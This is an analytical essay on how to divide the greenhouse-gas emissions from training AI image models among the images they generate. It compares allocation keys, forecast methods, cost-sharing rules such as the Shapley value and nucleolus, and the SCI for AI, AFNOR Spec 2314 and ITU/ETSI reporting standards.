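When an image tool runs on a general model that learned text, images and audio together, an assessor can't divide the joint training into separate processes, as ISO 14044 recommends where possible. The same processors handle all the material, often in the same batch, and all of it adjusts the same parameters. Training on text about chairs and shadows also helps the model follow image prompts that ask for them. If a late stage of training deals only with image generation, an assessor can separate that stage, but not the long joint run before it.

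Another approach is to compare the joint run with separate ones. Suppose the joint run emits 10,000 tonnes, a model for text and audio alone would have emitted 8,500, and an equally good image model alone would have emitted 3,000. Adding images to the text and audio model therefore caused 1,500 tonnes. The Shapley value averages the emissions images add when they come second (1,500 tonnes) and when they come first (3,000 tonnes), which gives 2,250 tonnes. Developers have little reason to train the separate models at full size for this comparison. Small trial versions might give an estimate, though the savings from joint training may not grow in proportion to model size.

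This leaves the substitutes. The shares below are invented, but each is plausible for a service that people use mostly for text.

| Allocation key | Images' share | Training emissions assigned to images |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, in tokens | 20% | 2,000 tonnes |
| Energy used for inference | 5% | 500 tonnes |
| Revenue | 2% | 200 tonnes |

Training emissions can be divided by the share of tokens that each type of data contributes, because the number of tokens is physically related to the emissions. For models of this type, Wang and colleagues estimate the computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, whether a token comes from a text or a picture. The pictures' share depends on how many tokens the model divides each one into. Two billion pictures added to 8 trillion tokens of text and audio make up 20% of the collection at 1,024 tokens each, and 6% at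 256. This difference reflects the extra computation that finer division takes. The weakness of this method is that many of the pictures teach the model to describe photographs or read documents, which serves people who never generate an image.

Splitting training emissions in proportion to inference energy reflects how people use the model, and an operator can measure that energy. But the shares keep changing after training ends. If engineers halve the energy per image, the training emissions assigned to images fall from 500 to about 256 tonnes. The other 244 tonnes are reassigned to text and audio, although the training hasn't changed.

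Revenue is a somewhat better key for allocating training emissions than for allocating a server's electricity, because developers train models partly for the income they expect. But a typical subscription covers both text and images, so dividing its price between them requires another key. The obvious one is use, which again means inference energy or something like it.

Training tokens are probably the best of the three for a published figure. The developer knows the number on the day of release, it doesn't change afterward, and another assessor with the same records would get the same answer. Pictures used only to teach recognition should be counted toward text where the developer can separate them from the other pictures.

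The choice matters less when the emissions are divided among more images. Divided among 100 billion images, 200 to 2,250 tonnes comes to between 0.002 g and about 0.02 g per image, which is small beside the 0.41 g for electricity. Divided among a billion images, it comes to between 0.2 g and 2.25 g per image.

### Research, factory equipment or production

Most rules for product footprints predate large AI models, so an assessor has to find the existing category that training most resembles. GHG Protocol's *Product Life Cycle Accounting and Reporting Standard* separates attributable processes, which become the product, make it or carry it through its life, from non-attributable processes, which are not directly connected to it. The non-attributable processes include capital goods, such as machinery, and corporate activities, such as research and development.

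Companies don't have to include non-attributable processes, but must say so if they do. To leave out an attributable process, a company has to disclose the exclusion and justify it, with an estimate showing that the process is insignificant. So under this standard, a company may leave training out whether it is likened to a factory machine or to research. The company has to justify the omission only if training counts as making the product.

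Both readings are defensible. The final run produces the parameters used to generate every image, so training can naturally be seen as making the product. *Understanding the Environmental Impact of Generative AI Services* takes roughly this view, treating training as part of producing a model. But the product here is the image, and the model produces it as a loom produces cloth. On that view, the final run manufactures a capital good, and the experiments before it are research.

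The loom is a closer comparison than research, though a model doesn't wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. A mill that doubles its cloth sales eventually needs more looms, whereas a developer can double its image sales by running the same model on more servers.

*Comparison of the GHG protocol with the ISO 14040 series* describes GHG Protocol's *Product Standard* as unclear about what counts as an attributable process, and training is a good example of the problem. A successor is in preparation, and in February 2026 GHG Protocol announced its nominees for a joint working group with ISO, so the wording may change.

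Even under the present wording, a company isn't entirely free to ignore training. GHG Protocol says companies should include a non-attributable process if they can't separate it from the attributable ones, or if they judge it relevant. For example, the clothing manufacturer TAL Apparel metered most of the steps in making a non-iron shirt, but not packing, which shared its electricity supply with research and product testing. It divided the unmetered electricity among all the factory's products and stated that the figure included research. An AI developer that runs experiments and customers' requests on the same unmetered servers is in a similar position.

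The company decides what is relevant, and the standard suggests size as one of the grounds. Its example is wind and hydroelectric power, where building the plant can cause a large part of the emissions. For size, it suggests the same threshold as for insignificance, where it mentions 1% as a rule of thumb.

By that measure, training is hard to leave out. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 of Stable Diffusion account for about 6% of the 360 tonnes. At 0.41 g of electricity emissions per image, a model whose training emitted 10,000 tonnes would have to make about 2.4 trillion images before training fell below 1%, which would take nearly 12 years at OpenAI's 4 billion images a week. If the model also handles text and audio, and images are assigned only the 200 tonnes given by the revenue key, it would take 12 weeks. OpenAI released a successor to version 2.5 of its image tool after eight weeks, though the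 two may well share a base model.

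## Dividing training emissions among images

Once an assessor has settled which training runs to count, the simplest way to divide them is by the number of images the model makes in its lifetime. Everything then depends on that number. For the 33,900 kWh that trained version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, the results are:

| Images in the model's lifetime | Training electricity per image | Training's share of the total if generating an image takes 1.38 Wh | The same at 0.345 Wh |
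|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.9 Wh | 96% | 99% |
| 100 million | 0.339 Wh | 20% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 0.034 Wh | 2% | 9% |

(The last two columns allow for both readings of the 1.38 Wh that Berthelot and colleagues measured per inference, which may cover one picture or four.)

Generating images has used as much electricity as training after about 25 million images at 1.38 Wh each, or after about 98 million at 0.345 Wh. If B is this break-even number and N is the number of images the model makes, then

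training's share of the total = B ÷ (B + N)

Training accounts for half of the total per image at break-even, 10% at nine times that number of images and 1% at 99 times. An error in N therefore changes the total much more for a little-used model. If generating an image takes 1.38 Wh, doubling N from one million to two million images lowers the total per image from 35.3 Wh to 18.3 Wh. Doubling it from 100 million to 200 million lowers the total only from 1.72 Wh to 1.55 Wh.

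For emissions, the break-even number also depends on the grids used for training and generation. If the developer trained the model on the average American grid, at 410 g per kilowatt-hour, and generates images in France, at 64 g, generation emissions equal training emissions after about 157 million images instead of 25 million.

In *The Carbon Intensity of Generative Design*, Wilson, Bagazinski and Yang use manufacturing terms, treating training as a fixed cost and generation as a variable cost. They found that generation causes most of the emissions of small models. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that inference may account for more than 90% of the computing for large language models, which would put those models at more than nine times the break-even point between training and inference.

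Training may not account for a small share of a popular model's emissions, because a developer that expects many users may also train a larger model. In the corporate example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, changing the assumed lifetime use by a factor of less than three moves training's share between 32% and 56%.

### Images made before anyone knows the total

The emissions of an image made in a model's first month have to be estimated long before anyone knows how many images the model will make in its lifetime. Suppose a developer uses 33,900 kWh to train a model and forecasts that it will make 100 million images. The model makes 2 million in its first month, 60 million in its first year, and 80 million by the time the developer retires it after two years. The table shows four ways of dividing the training electricity, applied to the two-millionth image, which was made on the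 last day of the first month.

| Method | Share on the day | Share after one year | Share at retirement | Sum over all 80 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of lifetime use | 0.339 Wh | 0.339 Wh | 0.339 Wh | 27.1 MWh |
| Use to date, with old figures updated | 16.95 Wh | 0.565 Wh | 0.424 Wh | 33.9 MWh |
| First year only, later images free | Not yet known | 0.565 Wh | 0.565 Wh | 33.9 MWh |
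| Forecast, corrected at retirement | 0.339 Wh | 0.339 Wh | 0.424 Wh | 33.9 MWh |

#### A forecast of lifetime use

With a forecast, the customer gets a figure immediately, and that figure never changes. In this case, however, the forecast leaves a fifth of the training electricity unassigned. If the model had made 150 million images, the shares would have added up to 50.9 MWh, 50% more than the training used.

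Errors of this kind can cancel out across several models. Suppose a developer trains two models, using 33.9 MWh for each, and forecasts that each will make 100 million images. One makes 10 million and the other 190 million. At 0.339 Wh per image, the shares add up to 67.8 MWh, the electricity used to train both. But the popular model's images are assigned 64.4 MWh, nearly twice what its training used, and the other model's images only 3.4 MWh. The developer's annual total is acceptable, but the shares are useless for comparing the two models. The errors also cancel only if forecasts are right on average, and a developer that wants a low figure per image has a reason to forecast high.

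Most published methods rely on a forecast or a similar estimate. Kim and colleagues suggest dividing training emissions among all the requests a developer expects. Berthelot and colleagues estimated the potential number of inferences from average visitor numbers and the average time a version stays online. The Carbon Trust accepts historical, forecast or estimated totals without ranking them, although the table shows that a forecast and a historical total can differ fiftyfold in the first month.

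#### Division by use to date

Dividing training emissions by the number of images made so far requires no forecast. The shares add up to the total on any date, provided everyone who holds an old figure replaces it with the new one.

If nobody updates the old figures, the error is enormous. The first image then carries all 33,900 kWh, the second carries half of that, the third a third, and so on. With T for the training electricity, the sum is

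T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N) ≈ T × (ln N + 0.58)

For 80 million images, this comes to about 19 times the electricity used in training. Calculating the figure once a year produces a much smaller error. The first 60 million images would be assigned 0.565 Wh each and the last 20 million 0.424 Wh each, for a total of 42.4 MWh, which is 25% more than training used.

#### A fixed period

The developer can also assign all the training energy to the first year's images and none to later ones. The two-millionth image then gets its final figure after one year instead of two, and the shares add up to the total. The drawback is that an image made on the last day of the year is assigned 0.565 Wh, while an identical one made the next morning is assigned none.

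Wolff (2011), in *Future of Socialism Part Two*, mentions a similar proposal for machines, one that accountants have taken seriously. The company would write off the whole price in the year of purchase and treat the machine as free after that. This makes some sense for later users, who can't undo the purchase, but the first year's users can't undo it either.

Assigning no training emissions to later images can also lead customers to choose a model that uses more energy to generate each image. Suppose an old model past its first year uses 1 Wh per image. Its replacement uses 0.6 Wh per image and is assigned another 0.565 Wh for training, for a total of 1.165 Wh. A customer who compares the totals stays with the old model and uses 0.4 Wh more to generate each image.

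The assessment of a year of Stable Diffusion by Berthelot and colleagues uses much the same method. It assigns all the training emissions to that year, leaving none for images that people made later with downloaded copies of version 1.5.

A less extreme alternative is to assign an equal share of the training energy to each month of the model's life, which is 1,412 kWh a month over two years. Each image made in the first month is then assigned 0.71 Wh. If the model makes only 200,000 images in its last month, each of those is assigned 7.1 Wh. This method requires a forecast of how many months the model will be used instead of how many images it will make, and a developer that decides when to replace its models can probably forecast the months better. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts time as a fallback for dividing hardware emissions, but warns that it can misallocate them if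 use varies over the equipment's life. The use of a model probably varies more, since a rival's release can draw away its users within weeks.

#### Correction afterwards

The white paper is clearer about models that a developer replaces early. If a successor arrives sooner than expected, the forecast of the old model's lifetime should be corrected so that its training emissions are spread over its actual lifetime.

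One option is for the developer to restate all the old figures. Every image then has the same figure, 0.424 Wh, but customers have to reopen reports they have already filed. A customer who bought a million images in the first month would have to add 85 kWh to its report, or about 35 kg of CO2e at the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

The developer can instead leave the old figures alone and assign the shortfall to later images. Suppose it realises after a year that only 20 million more images will follow. The first 60 million have been assigned 20.3 MWh, so the remaining 13.6 MWh is divided among the last 20 million, at 0.678 Wh each. The shares then sum to the training total, and nobody has to revise a report, but later users are assigned twice as much per image as earlier ones because of someone else's bad forecast. The method also fails if the developer retires the model without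 warning, since there are no later images to assign the rest to.

Restating is better for comparing models. Customers could reasonably ignore corrections as small as 35 kg, as long as the developer keeps the difference in its own accounts.

### Equal shares or shares by energy

The calculations so far give every image an equal share of the training emissions. The main alternative is to divide those emissions in proportion to the electricity used to generate each image.

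Suppose training a model took 100 MWh, and the model makes 50 million small images at 0.5 Wh each and 50 million large ones at 3.5 Wh each. If the training energy is divided equally, each image is assigned 1 Wh. Generating all the images takes 200 MWh, so if the training energy is instead divided in proportion to generation energy, each image is assigned half a watt-hour for every watt-hour used to generate it.

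| | Small image | Large image |
|---|---|---|
| Generation alone | 0.5 Wh | 3.5 Wh |
| Total with equal shares | 1.5 Wh | 4.5 Wh |
| Total with shares by energy | 0.75 Wh | 5.25 Wh |

Carbon Trust compared equal shares with division by energy for video and prefers division by energy. It expects generation to cause most of a video's emissions, and it writes for users, who can choose a lower resolution. It argues that equal shares in effect shift some of the training emissions of high-resolution videos onto low-resolution ones. Division by energy keeps training at the same percentage of a video's total emissions at every resolution and gives users a stronger reason to choose a lower one.

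It also concedes that equal shares are a simple and fair way to divide emissions that have already happened. It acknowledges that dividing them by energy use may need data that are harder to collect, and doesn't fully reflect how the system responds to what a user does.

Carbon Trust gives that last concession too little weight. A user who chooses a small image instead of a large one saves 3 Wh, because the training energy is the same either way. The two totals differ by 3 Wh if every image gets an equal share of the training energy, but by 4.5 Wh if the shares are proportional to the energy used to generate each image, which overstates the saving by half. The method Carbon Trust prefers for guiding users is therefore the less accurate one for choosing a resolution.

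When a user is deciding whether to make a small image at all, division by energy gives a total closer to what the user would save by not making it. That saving is 0.5 Wh. The total is three times as large under equal shares, but only one and a half times as large under division by energy. For a large image, equal shares come slightly closer. Which method is less misleading depends on the decision, because equal shares add the same amount to every image, while division by energy adds an amount proportional to the energy used to make the image.

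Dividing training emissions equally requires a forecast of how many images the model will make, and dividing them by energy also requires a forecast of the mix of image sizes. Suppose the developer correctly forecasts 100 million images, but 80 million of them turn out to be small, so generation takes 110 MWh instead of the expected 200 MWh. At the planned rate of half a watt-hour of training per watt-hour of generation, the developer assigns only 55 of the 100 MWh of training energy to the images.

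Efficiency gains also change each image's share of the training emissions, as they do when emissions are divided between images and text. If engineers halve the electricity used to generate large images, the total for a small image rises from 0.75 Wh to 0.94 Wh because its share of training grows.

An advantage of dividing training emissions by energy use is that nobody has to decide what counts as one image. If emissions are divided by number of images, a provider that returns four pictures on a single sheet could count the sheet as one image and cut its share of training emissions to a quarter. Dividing by energy prevents this because the sheet takes the same electricity to generate however the pictures are counted.

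A third approach, easily confused with division by energy, sets training emissions at a percentage of the *emissions* from generation. Carbon Trust does this in its film case study for videos made in the cloud, with 10%, 50% and 100% as its low, middle and high assumptions. At 100%, a second of 720p video is assigned 17 g of training emissions if it is generated in a data centre in the United States, but 3 g if it is generated in one in France. This difference is an error, because both figures assume the same model, whose training emissions were fixed before either video was made. For models that run on the studio's own computers, Carbon Trust avoids the error by using a fixed number of grams per kilowatt-hour of generation.

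### Open models on private computers

The developer of an open model can't count the images that people make on their own machines, so an assessor has to guess. Carbon Trust's estimates for an open video model show how far the guesses can diverge:

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training emissions | 50 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 500 tonnes |
| Users in a year | 420,000 | 84,000 | 16,800 |
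| Videos per user | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Electricity for all videos, at 93 Wh each | 39.1 GWh | 3.9 GWh | 0.39 GWh |
| Training emissions per kWh of generation | 0.001 kg | 0.026 kg | 1.28 kg |

The result varies by a factor of a thousand: ten from the assumed training emissions and a hundred from the assumed use. At the American average of 0.41 kg per kilowatt-hour, training adds 0.3% to the emissions from electricity in the low case, 6% in the middle case and 312% in the high case. If the same rates applied to an image that takes 1 Wh, its share of training emissions would be between 0.001 g and 1.3 g.

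In the case study, the studio's workstations used 794 kWh to generate videos for the scene. This adds about 1 kg of training emissions at the low rate and about 1,016 kg at the high rate. Carbon Trust's estimate for the whole scene on the American grid is about 900 to 2,100 kg, so most of that range comes from a guess about how many other people use the model.

The guess is based on one observation, that people downloaded a version of the model 6,826 times in a month. At that rate, there would be about 82,000 downloads in a year, close to the 84,000 users in the middle case. The low and high cases divide and multiply the number of users by five and the number of videos per user by two. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since some people who download the model never run it and others run it every day.

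The two ends of the range are also less likely than the middle, because Carbon Trust pairs the smallest training emissions with the heaviest use and the largest with the lightest. If anything, a model that took more training would probably attract more users. Pairing 500 tonnes with the heaviest use instead gives 0.013 kg per kilowatt-hour, and pairing 50 tonnes with the lightest gives 0.13 kg, only a tenfold difference.

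The estimates count one year of use, so they are another example of dividing training emissions over a fixed period and assigning none to later images. If people used the model at the same rate for three years, spreading the training emissions over all three would cut each value to a third.

### Thomas's case against allocation

Better counts would narrow Carbon Trust's range, but they wouldn't settle whether to divide training emissions by images or by energy, or whether to assign any to the second year's images. Accountants have argued over the same problem for decades. In monographs published with the American Accounting Association in 1969 and 1974, accounting professor Arthur L. Thomas argued that allocations of joint costs are arbitrary and "incorrigible", meaning that no fact outside the accounts could confirm or refute them. Grinyer and Kouhy still describe the problem as unresolved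 in *Matching and incorrigibility*.

Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, explains the argument with an example about depreciation, the yearly share of an asset's cost. An accountant might justify that share by what the asset contributes to the firm's revenue. This works if each asset earns money on its own, but assets usually affect one another's earnings. Project A alone would have first-year depreciation of $178 and project B alone $54, but together they have $227, not the sum of $232. A's part of the $227 is $178 if A came first and $173 if it was added to B. The accountant could equally well give each project half, and no one could prove this wrong from the firm's cash records.

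Whichever image comes first requires all 33,900 kWh of training energy, and later images add nothing to that total. It is possible to check the total with a meter and the count of 80 million images with the server's logs, but no measurement of the two-millionth image would show whether its share is 0.339, 0.424 or 0.565 Wh.

Wolff, drawing on Thomas's monographs, warns that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it neutral, because it can favour the same division of a firm year after year. Similarly, giving each image an equal share of training emissions always favours people who make large images, compared with dividing the emissions by energy use.

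Thomas concluded that accountants should stop allocating. Eckel replied that this doesn't follow from the arbitrariness of current methods. Accountants could instead redefine income so that a single allocation method meets the purpose. For images, this would mean defining the purpose of the training share before choosing a rule. This helps in some cases. For example, a user who wants to know the saving from a smaller image should get equal training shares or none. It helps much less when the purpose is to divide the total fairly.

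### What cost-sharing axioms can settle

Game theorists approach fairness by listing axioms, or conditions that any acceptable rule should meet, and working out which rules meet them all. Callen answers Thomas this way, with three axioms for depreciation similar to the properties Han and colleagues list for the Shapley value. For example, an asset that doesn't affect the rest of the firm should get a share that depends only on its own costs and revenues. Again, only the Shapley value meets all three axioms.

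Callen concludes that allocations need not be incorrigible, because anyone who accepts the axioms can show that every other rule is wrong. But this uses "incorrigible" in a different sense from Thomas, who wanted evidence from outside the accounts. Callen's proof rests on premises that accountants would first have to accept. Callen more or less concedes this, writing that without a uniquely justifiable scheme "Thomas is probably correct".

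The axioms are still useful because they rule out some divisions that look harmless. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, describes two tests for any group that shares a cost. The group's share shouldn't be more than the cost of serving it alone, or less than what it adds to the cost of serving everyone else.

When all images depend on one training run, any division passes these tests if its shares add up to the run's emissions and none are negative. Any group of images would have needed the whole run by itself, and adding a group to the others causes no extra training emissions. By these tests, then, the small videos in Carbon Trust's comparison don't subsidise the large ones if both need the same training. Equal shares follow only from the further axiom that images with the same effect on emissions should get the same share.

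The tests become more useful when some images need additional training. Young's example is an airport runway, whose cost depends on the largest aircraft that uses it. The Shapley value divides the cost of a runway for the smallest aircraft equally among all landings. It then divides the extra cost for the next size equally among all landings except those by the smallest aircraft, and so on. At Birmingham airport in 1968–69, a runway for the Boeing 707 cost 79% more than one for the Fokker Friendship. Yet the charge for each 707 landing was 33 times the charge for a Friendship landing, mainly because only 22 landings shared the cost of the last extension.

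Suppose a 60 MWh general training stage serves all 100 million images a model makes, and another 40 MWh stage teaches it to make high-resolution images, which account for 25 million of the total. Each image's share of the general stage is 0.6 Wh. Each high-resolution image also has a 1.6 Wh share of the second stage, for a total of 2.2 Wh. The same calculation works if the 40 MWh instead went into retraining the model after its first 75 million images.

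Dividing the 100 MWh equally would give every image 1 Wh. The 75 million ordinary images would then be assigned 75 MWh, although training a model just for them would have taken 60 MWh, so they would be subsidising the others. *Cost-allocation principles for pipeline capacity and usage* similarly reports that the "postage-stamp" toll on pipelines fails a minimal set of commonly applied principles.

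The calculation assumes that an assessor can tell which training stages each image required. This is easy if the developer still uses the earlier version of the model to make ordinary images. If the final version makes all the images, the high-resolution training has also changed the parameters used to make ordinary images, and may have improved those images. The assessor then has to decide whether to count that stage as required for ordinary images, even though the earlier version could have made them without it.

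Even when the stages are clear, several rules pass both tests:

| Rule | Each ordinary image | Each high-resolution image |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (fails the tests) | 1.0 Wh | 1.0 Wh |
| Shapley value, with each image as a participant | 0.6 Wh | 2.2 Wh |
| Shapley value, with each kind of image as a participant | 0.4 Wh | 2.8 Wh |
| Nucleolus, with each image as a participant | 0.8 Wh | 1.6 Wh |

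The nucleolus is an alternative to the Shapley value. It makes the smallest gain of any group as large as possible, where a group's gain is what it would carry alone minus what it carries when training is shared. Here, the groups that gain least are those containing all the images but one. Such a group needs 100 MWh with or without the missing image, so it gains only the share that this image carries. The nucleolus therefore makes the smallest share carried by any image as large as possible. That share is almost exactly 0.8 Wh, at which point the ordinary images together carry the full 60 MWh they would have needed alone.

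The Shapley value has been proven to be the only rule that meets its axioms, and the nucleolus the only one that meets a different set. The best known of the nucleolus's axioms is consistency, which requires that applying the rule again to any subgroup's part of the cost leaves the division unchanged. Billera and Heath (1982), in *Allocation of Shared Costs*, prove that exactly one procedure for calculating costs per unit has four properties they consider desirable. An assessor who doubts one of those properties need not use that procedure.

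The choice of method can matter even when everyone agrees on the costs. Young compares four methods for sharing the cost of a water system among Swedish municipalities, and the share of one group of municipalities ranges from 3.9 to 6.6 million crowns. For training stages, the case for the Shapley value is stronger than this range suggests. Young considers it uniquely desirable for costs of this type, where adding a participant never costs more when the group is larger. For such costs it passes both tests, and no participant's share falls when its contribution to the cost rises. Some other methods lack this last property, and a participant can even get a rebate when the project overruns its budget.

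As with a server's batches, the result depends on what counts as a participant. Young illustrates this with a mathematician who gives three lectures in Boston, two in New York and one in Chicago on a single trip. The fare could be divided among the three hosts, the six lectures or the minutes of talking. Training emissions could be divided among images, requests, users or watt-hours of generation. In the example with small and large images, counting each image as a participant gives equal shares, and counting each watt-hour gives Carbon Trust's division by energy. The same axioms apply in both cases, so they can't be used to choose between the two keys.

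Young suggests testing a fairness principle by asking whether parties with different interests would accept it voluntarily. People who make only ordinary images could reasonably refuse a share of 1 Wh per image, since training a model for them alone would have used 0.8 Wh per image. They would not have this objection to a share of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 Wh. Presumably they would prefer 0.4 Wh, while people who make high-resolution images would prefer that ordinary images be assigned 0.8 Wh.

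## What the reporting standards and proposals require

A developer that publishes a carbon figure for its images could leave many of these choices to a standard. Three detailed methods for AI have appeared since 2024, one each from the Green Software Foundation, the French standards body AFNOR, and, jointly, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the European standards body ETSI. All three are voluntary, and they differ on whether an image's figure should include any emissions from training. The European Union's AI Act is binding on developers, but it requires them to report energy use instead of carbon emissions, and the public can't see the figures.

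### SCI for AI gives training a separate score

The Green Software Foundation is an industry group whose steering members include Google and Microsoft. Its general specification for software, which contains the formula for hardware emissions given earlier, became an ISO standard in 2024. In early 2025, members held workshops on extending it to AI. According to the group's *SCI for AI Assembly Report* (2025), they agreed that emissions from training, testing and evaluating a model should count as embodied emissions, like those from making a server. They also wanted an exact rule for dividing training emissions among units of output, and expected this to be harder than dividing hardware emissions. They considered a standard clear if two teams could apply it independently to the same system and get comparable figures.

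The specification that the Green Software Foundation ratified in late 2025 calls on providers to disclose two scores instead of dividing training emissions among outputs, according to the foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*. The provider score covers developing, training and deploying the model, and the consumer score covers inference and monitoring.

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) also lists different units for the two scores. An image generator's consumer score is in grams per image. The developer can report the provider score in grams per arithmetic operation, per training token or per parameter.

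Suppose training a model with 10 billion parameters emits 410 tonnes, and generating an image emits 0.41 g. The developer could then report 0.041 g per parameter and 0.41 g per image. These figures have different units, so readers can't add them to get a total per image. A reader who knows the number of parameters can calculate the 410 tonnes and divide them among images by whatever rule they prefer, but developers of closed models often keep that number secret.

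The foundation separates the scores so that each covers emissions its audience can influence. This makes the consumer score similar to a marginal figure, except that it still includes a share of the emissions from making the servers. Users can't undo those emissions or the ones from training. The workshop's approach was more consistent because it treated both as past investments to spread over later use.

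The provider score is a poor guide to a developer's total training emissions. If a developer doubles both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, training emissions quadruple on the same hardware and grid, but the score per operation stays the same and the scores per token and per parameter only double. The foundation presents the three units as measures of different kinds of efficiency, and they are reasonable for that purpose. But the workshop also wanted the standard to encourage developers to reduce the carbon footprint of training, and a developer that reports per operation cannot improve its score just by training a smaller model.

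The unit for images is underspecified too. The foundation lists it only as an image generated, although the settings alone can change the electricity used to generate an image by a factor of 70.

Companies calculate their own SCI for AI scores, and the Green Software Foundation acknowledges that nobody has to verify them. Experience with the specification is also limited. The foundation's *SCI for AI Bootcamp* describes a programme, running from June to September 2026, in which Amadeus, AVEVA, Schneider Electric and Siemens each applied the specification to one of their own AI systems. One participant knew how much data moved through its system but not how much power the hardware used, because it did not own the hardware. The foundation planned to submit the specification to ISO later that year.

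### AFNOR Spec 2314 starts from a year of requests

The French environment ministry launched the project behind AFNOR's *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, also known as Spec 2314, and more than a hundred people contributed to it in the first half of 2024. Its English summary, AFNOR's *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), calls for producers and providers of AI services to do the measuring and for clients and civil society to evaluate their statements. According to the foreword, readers should not present the document as a French standard or treat it as law.

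The functional unit for an AI system is making it available for one year for x requests. The year's emissions are

ax + b + cy

where a is the emissions from one inference, b those from training and other fixed costs, c those from one retraining, and y the number of retrainings in the year. In the worked example near the start, a is 0.41 g and b is 16.7 tonnes. If each of the 150 million pictures counts as a request, the year comes to 78.2 tonnes, or 0.52 g per picture. Retraining the model every month, at half a tonne each time, would add 6 tonnes and raise the figure to 0.56 g.

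AFNOR's second unit, for a complete service, is providing that service to all its users for a year. This unit also covers web hosting, networks and users' devices. AFNOR's annexes use Stable Diffusion as the example.

AFNOR's method counts more of the training than most methods do. Assessors have to include every training run, including unsuccessful ones, as well as data collection and preparation. If a developer uses an existing data set, the developer's share of that data set's emissions depends on how many times people are expected to download it over its lifetime. If the system contains a model that other systems also use, such as a text encoder, AFNOR divides that model's emissions in proportion to the number of inferences it will perform in its lifetime.

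Read literally, the formula treats the main model differently from a component, because it adds all of b to the year under assessment however long the model stays in use. Suppose a model whose training emitted 410 tonnes makes 500 million images a year for two years. If it were a component of another developer's system, it would add 205 tonnes a year to that system's assessment. In its own developer's assessment, it adds 410 tonnes, and another 410 tonnes if the developer uses the same formula the next year. Spreading b over the model's life would solve this, but the text doesn't require it.

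Demand must also be stable or grow at a known rate during that year. This requirement suits a spam filter better than an image tool that its developer may replace within weeks.

AFNOR adds that an assessment of this sort can only compare two systems, not give an absolute result. The 0.52 g is therefore useful only for comparison with another model's figure. That comparison is fair only if the two models have similar lifetimes, because the formula overstates the emissions of a model that stays in use for three years.

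### ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135

ITU (2026) approved its method, Recommendation L.1801, on 6 February. ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), or ES 204 135, has the same technical content. ETSI put the final draft to a vote of its members in April. The guidelines are for anyone carrying out a life cycle assessment of an AI system. They come closest to fully addressing training emissions, because they include them, suggest how to divide them and require assessors to report them separately.

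The guidelines place a model's initial training in the production stage, alongside hardware manufacturing. Inference and continual learning belong to the use stage. Assessors must report initial training and continual learning separately, because they can measure initial training but have to estimate continual learning.

#### Dividing a foundation model

For foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks, the guidelines divide training emissions "by estimated inference volumes and number of derived models where available". They don't specify how to combine the two quantities, which can give very different results.

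In the earlier example of a base model, training emitted 100 tonnes, the developer's own service made 500 million images, and 1,000 derived models made 500,000 images each. Dividing the emissions by inference volume assigns 0.1 g to every image. Dividing them equally among the 1,001 models assigns about 100 kg to each, or 0.0002 g for each of the developer's images and 0.2 g for each image from a derived model.

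Inference volume is the better basis for allocation, because a derived model that hardly anyone uses shouldn't get the same share of emissions as a popular service. The number of derived models is probably most useful for estimating total inference volume when nobody can count the images directly.

Models that aren't foundation models but serve as inputs to other models also pass on part of their emissions, in proportion to the inference volume of the model that uses them. This applies to "knowledge transfer", which presumably includes distillation, so the rule conflicts with *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, which assigns none of a teacher model's training emissions to its student. In the earlier example, training the teacher emitted 1,000 tonnes, and the student was assigned 50 tonnes under that paper's approach. If the student makes a tenth of the two models' combined images, dividing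 the teacher's training emissions by inference volume adds another 100 tonnes to the student's share.

ETSI acknowledges in its notes that the rules are unfinished. It advises caution because growing use of AI will change inference volumes, suggests considering a model's downloads and age, and says that further guidance would help.

#### When an update becomes a new system

The guidelines are clearer about when one life cycle ends and another begins. An AI system remains the same system through updates, bug fixes and retraining unless the requirements set at its inception change, in which case it becomes a new system.

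The number of life cycles for an image tool with frequent new versions can depend on how the developer words those requirements. If the requirement was to generate images from prompts, several versions might share one long life cycle and all its training emissions. If the developer regards searching the web before drawing as a new requirement, the version that adds it starts a new life cycle.

#### Bytes as a unit

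ETSI's example of a functional unit for image generation is "X bytes". The number of bytes mostly reflects the file format, although ETSI argues in an annex that it also captures the quality of the image. The same picture might take 1.5 megabytes in a format that preserves every pixel and 0.3 megabytes after compression, with little visible difference. If the picture's emissions are 0.41 g, the larger file works out at 0.27 g per megabyte and the smaller one at 1.37 g. A provider could therefore cut its published figure to a fifth by sending bigger files.

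The guidelines give bytes only as an example of a unit. They recommend including quality in the unit and allow figures per prompt if those figures cover the full life cycle. An assessor can therefore use an image of stated size and minimum quality as the unit and still comply.

#### Electricity

The guidelines recommend market-based emission factors where the assessor knows them, and describe them as the most accurate. AFNOR prefers location-based factors, and the Green Software Foundation accepts only those. Google's market-based and location-based figures for its own electricity differed by a factor of 3.7, so the choice between them can matter more than how training is counted.

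The reporting requirements are stricter. Assessors must carry out uncertainty and sensitivity analyses, explain their assumptions, and state whether they comply with the guidelines fully or in part. A sensitivity analysis could show how the per-image figure changes with the forecast of how many images the model will generate over its lifetime.

### Figures that cover inference only

AI Energy Score, a widely used tool from Hugging Face, Salesforce, Cohere, Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, leaves out training. It runs models on standardised hardware and publishes the results on a leaderboard. The Green Software Foundation reviewed it in July 2025 and found that it measures only the energy that graphics processors use during inference, per 1,000 requests. Other components, such as main processors, memory and storage, can add 30% or more to that energy. At Google, main processors and memory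 added about 43% to the energy used by the AI processors.

These omissions matter little when a developer uses the tool as intended, to choose between two models for the same servers, but they matter a lot when someone multiplies the score by a number of images to get a company's footprint.

EcoLogits estimates the emissions of requests to commercial models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders can't measure directly. Like the consumer score in SCI for AI, it includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware but none from training. In its review, the foundation praises EcoLogits as easy to build into software but notes that users can't adjust the method behind the values.

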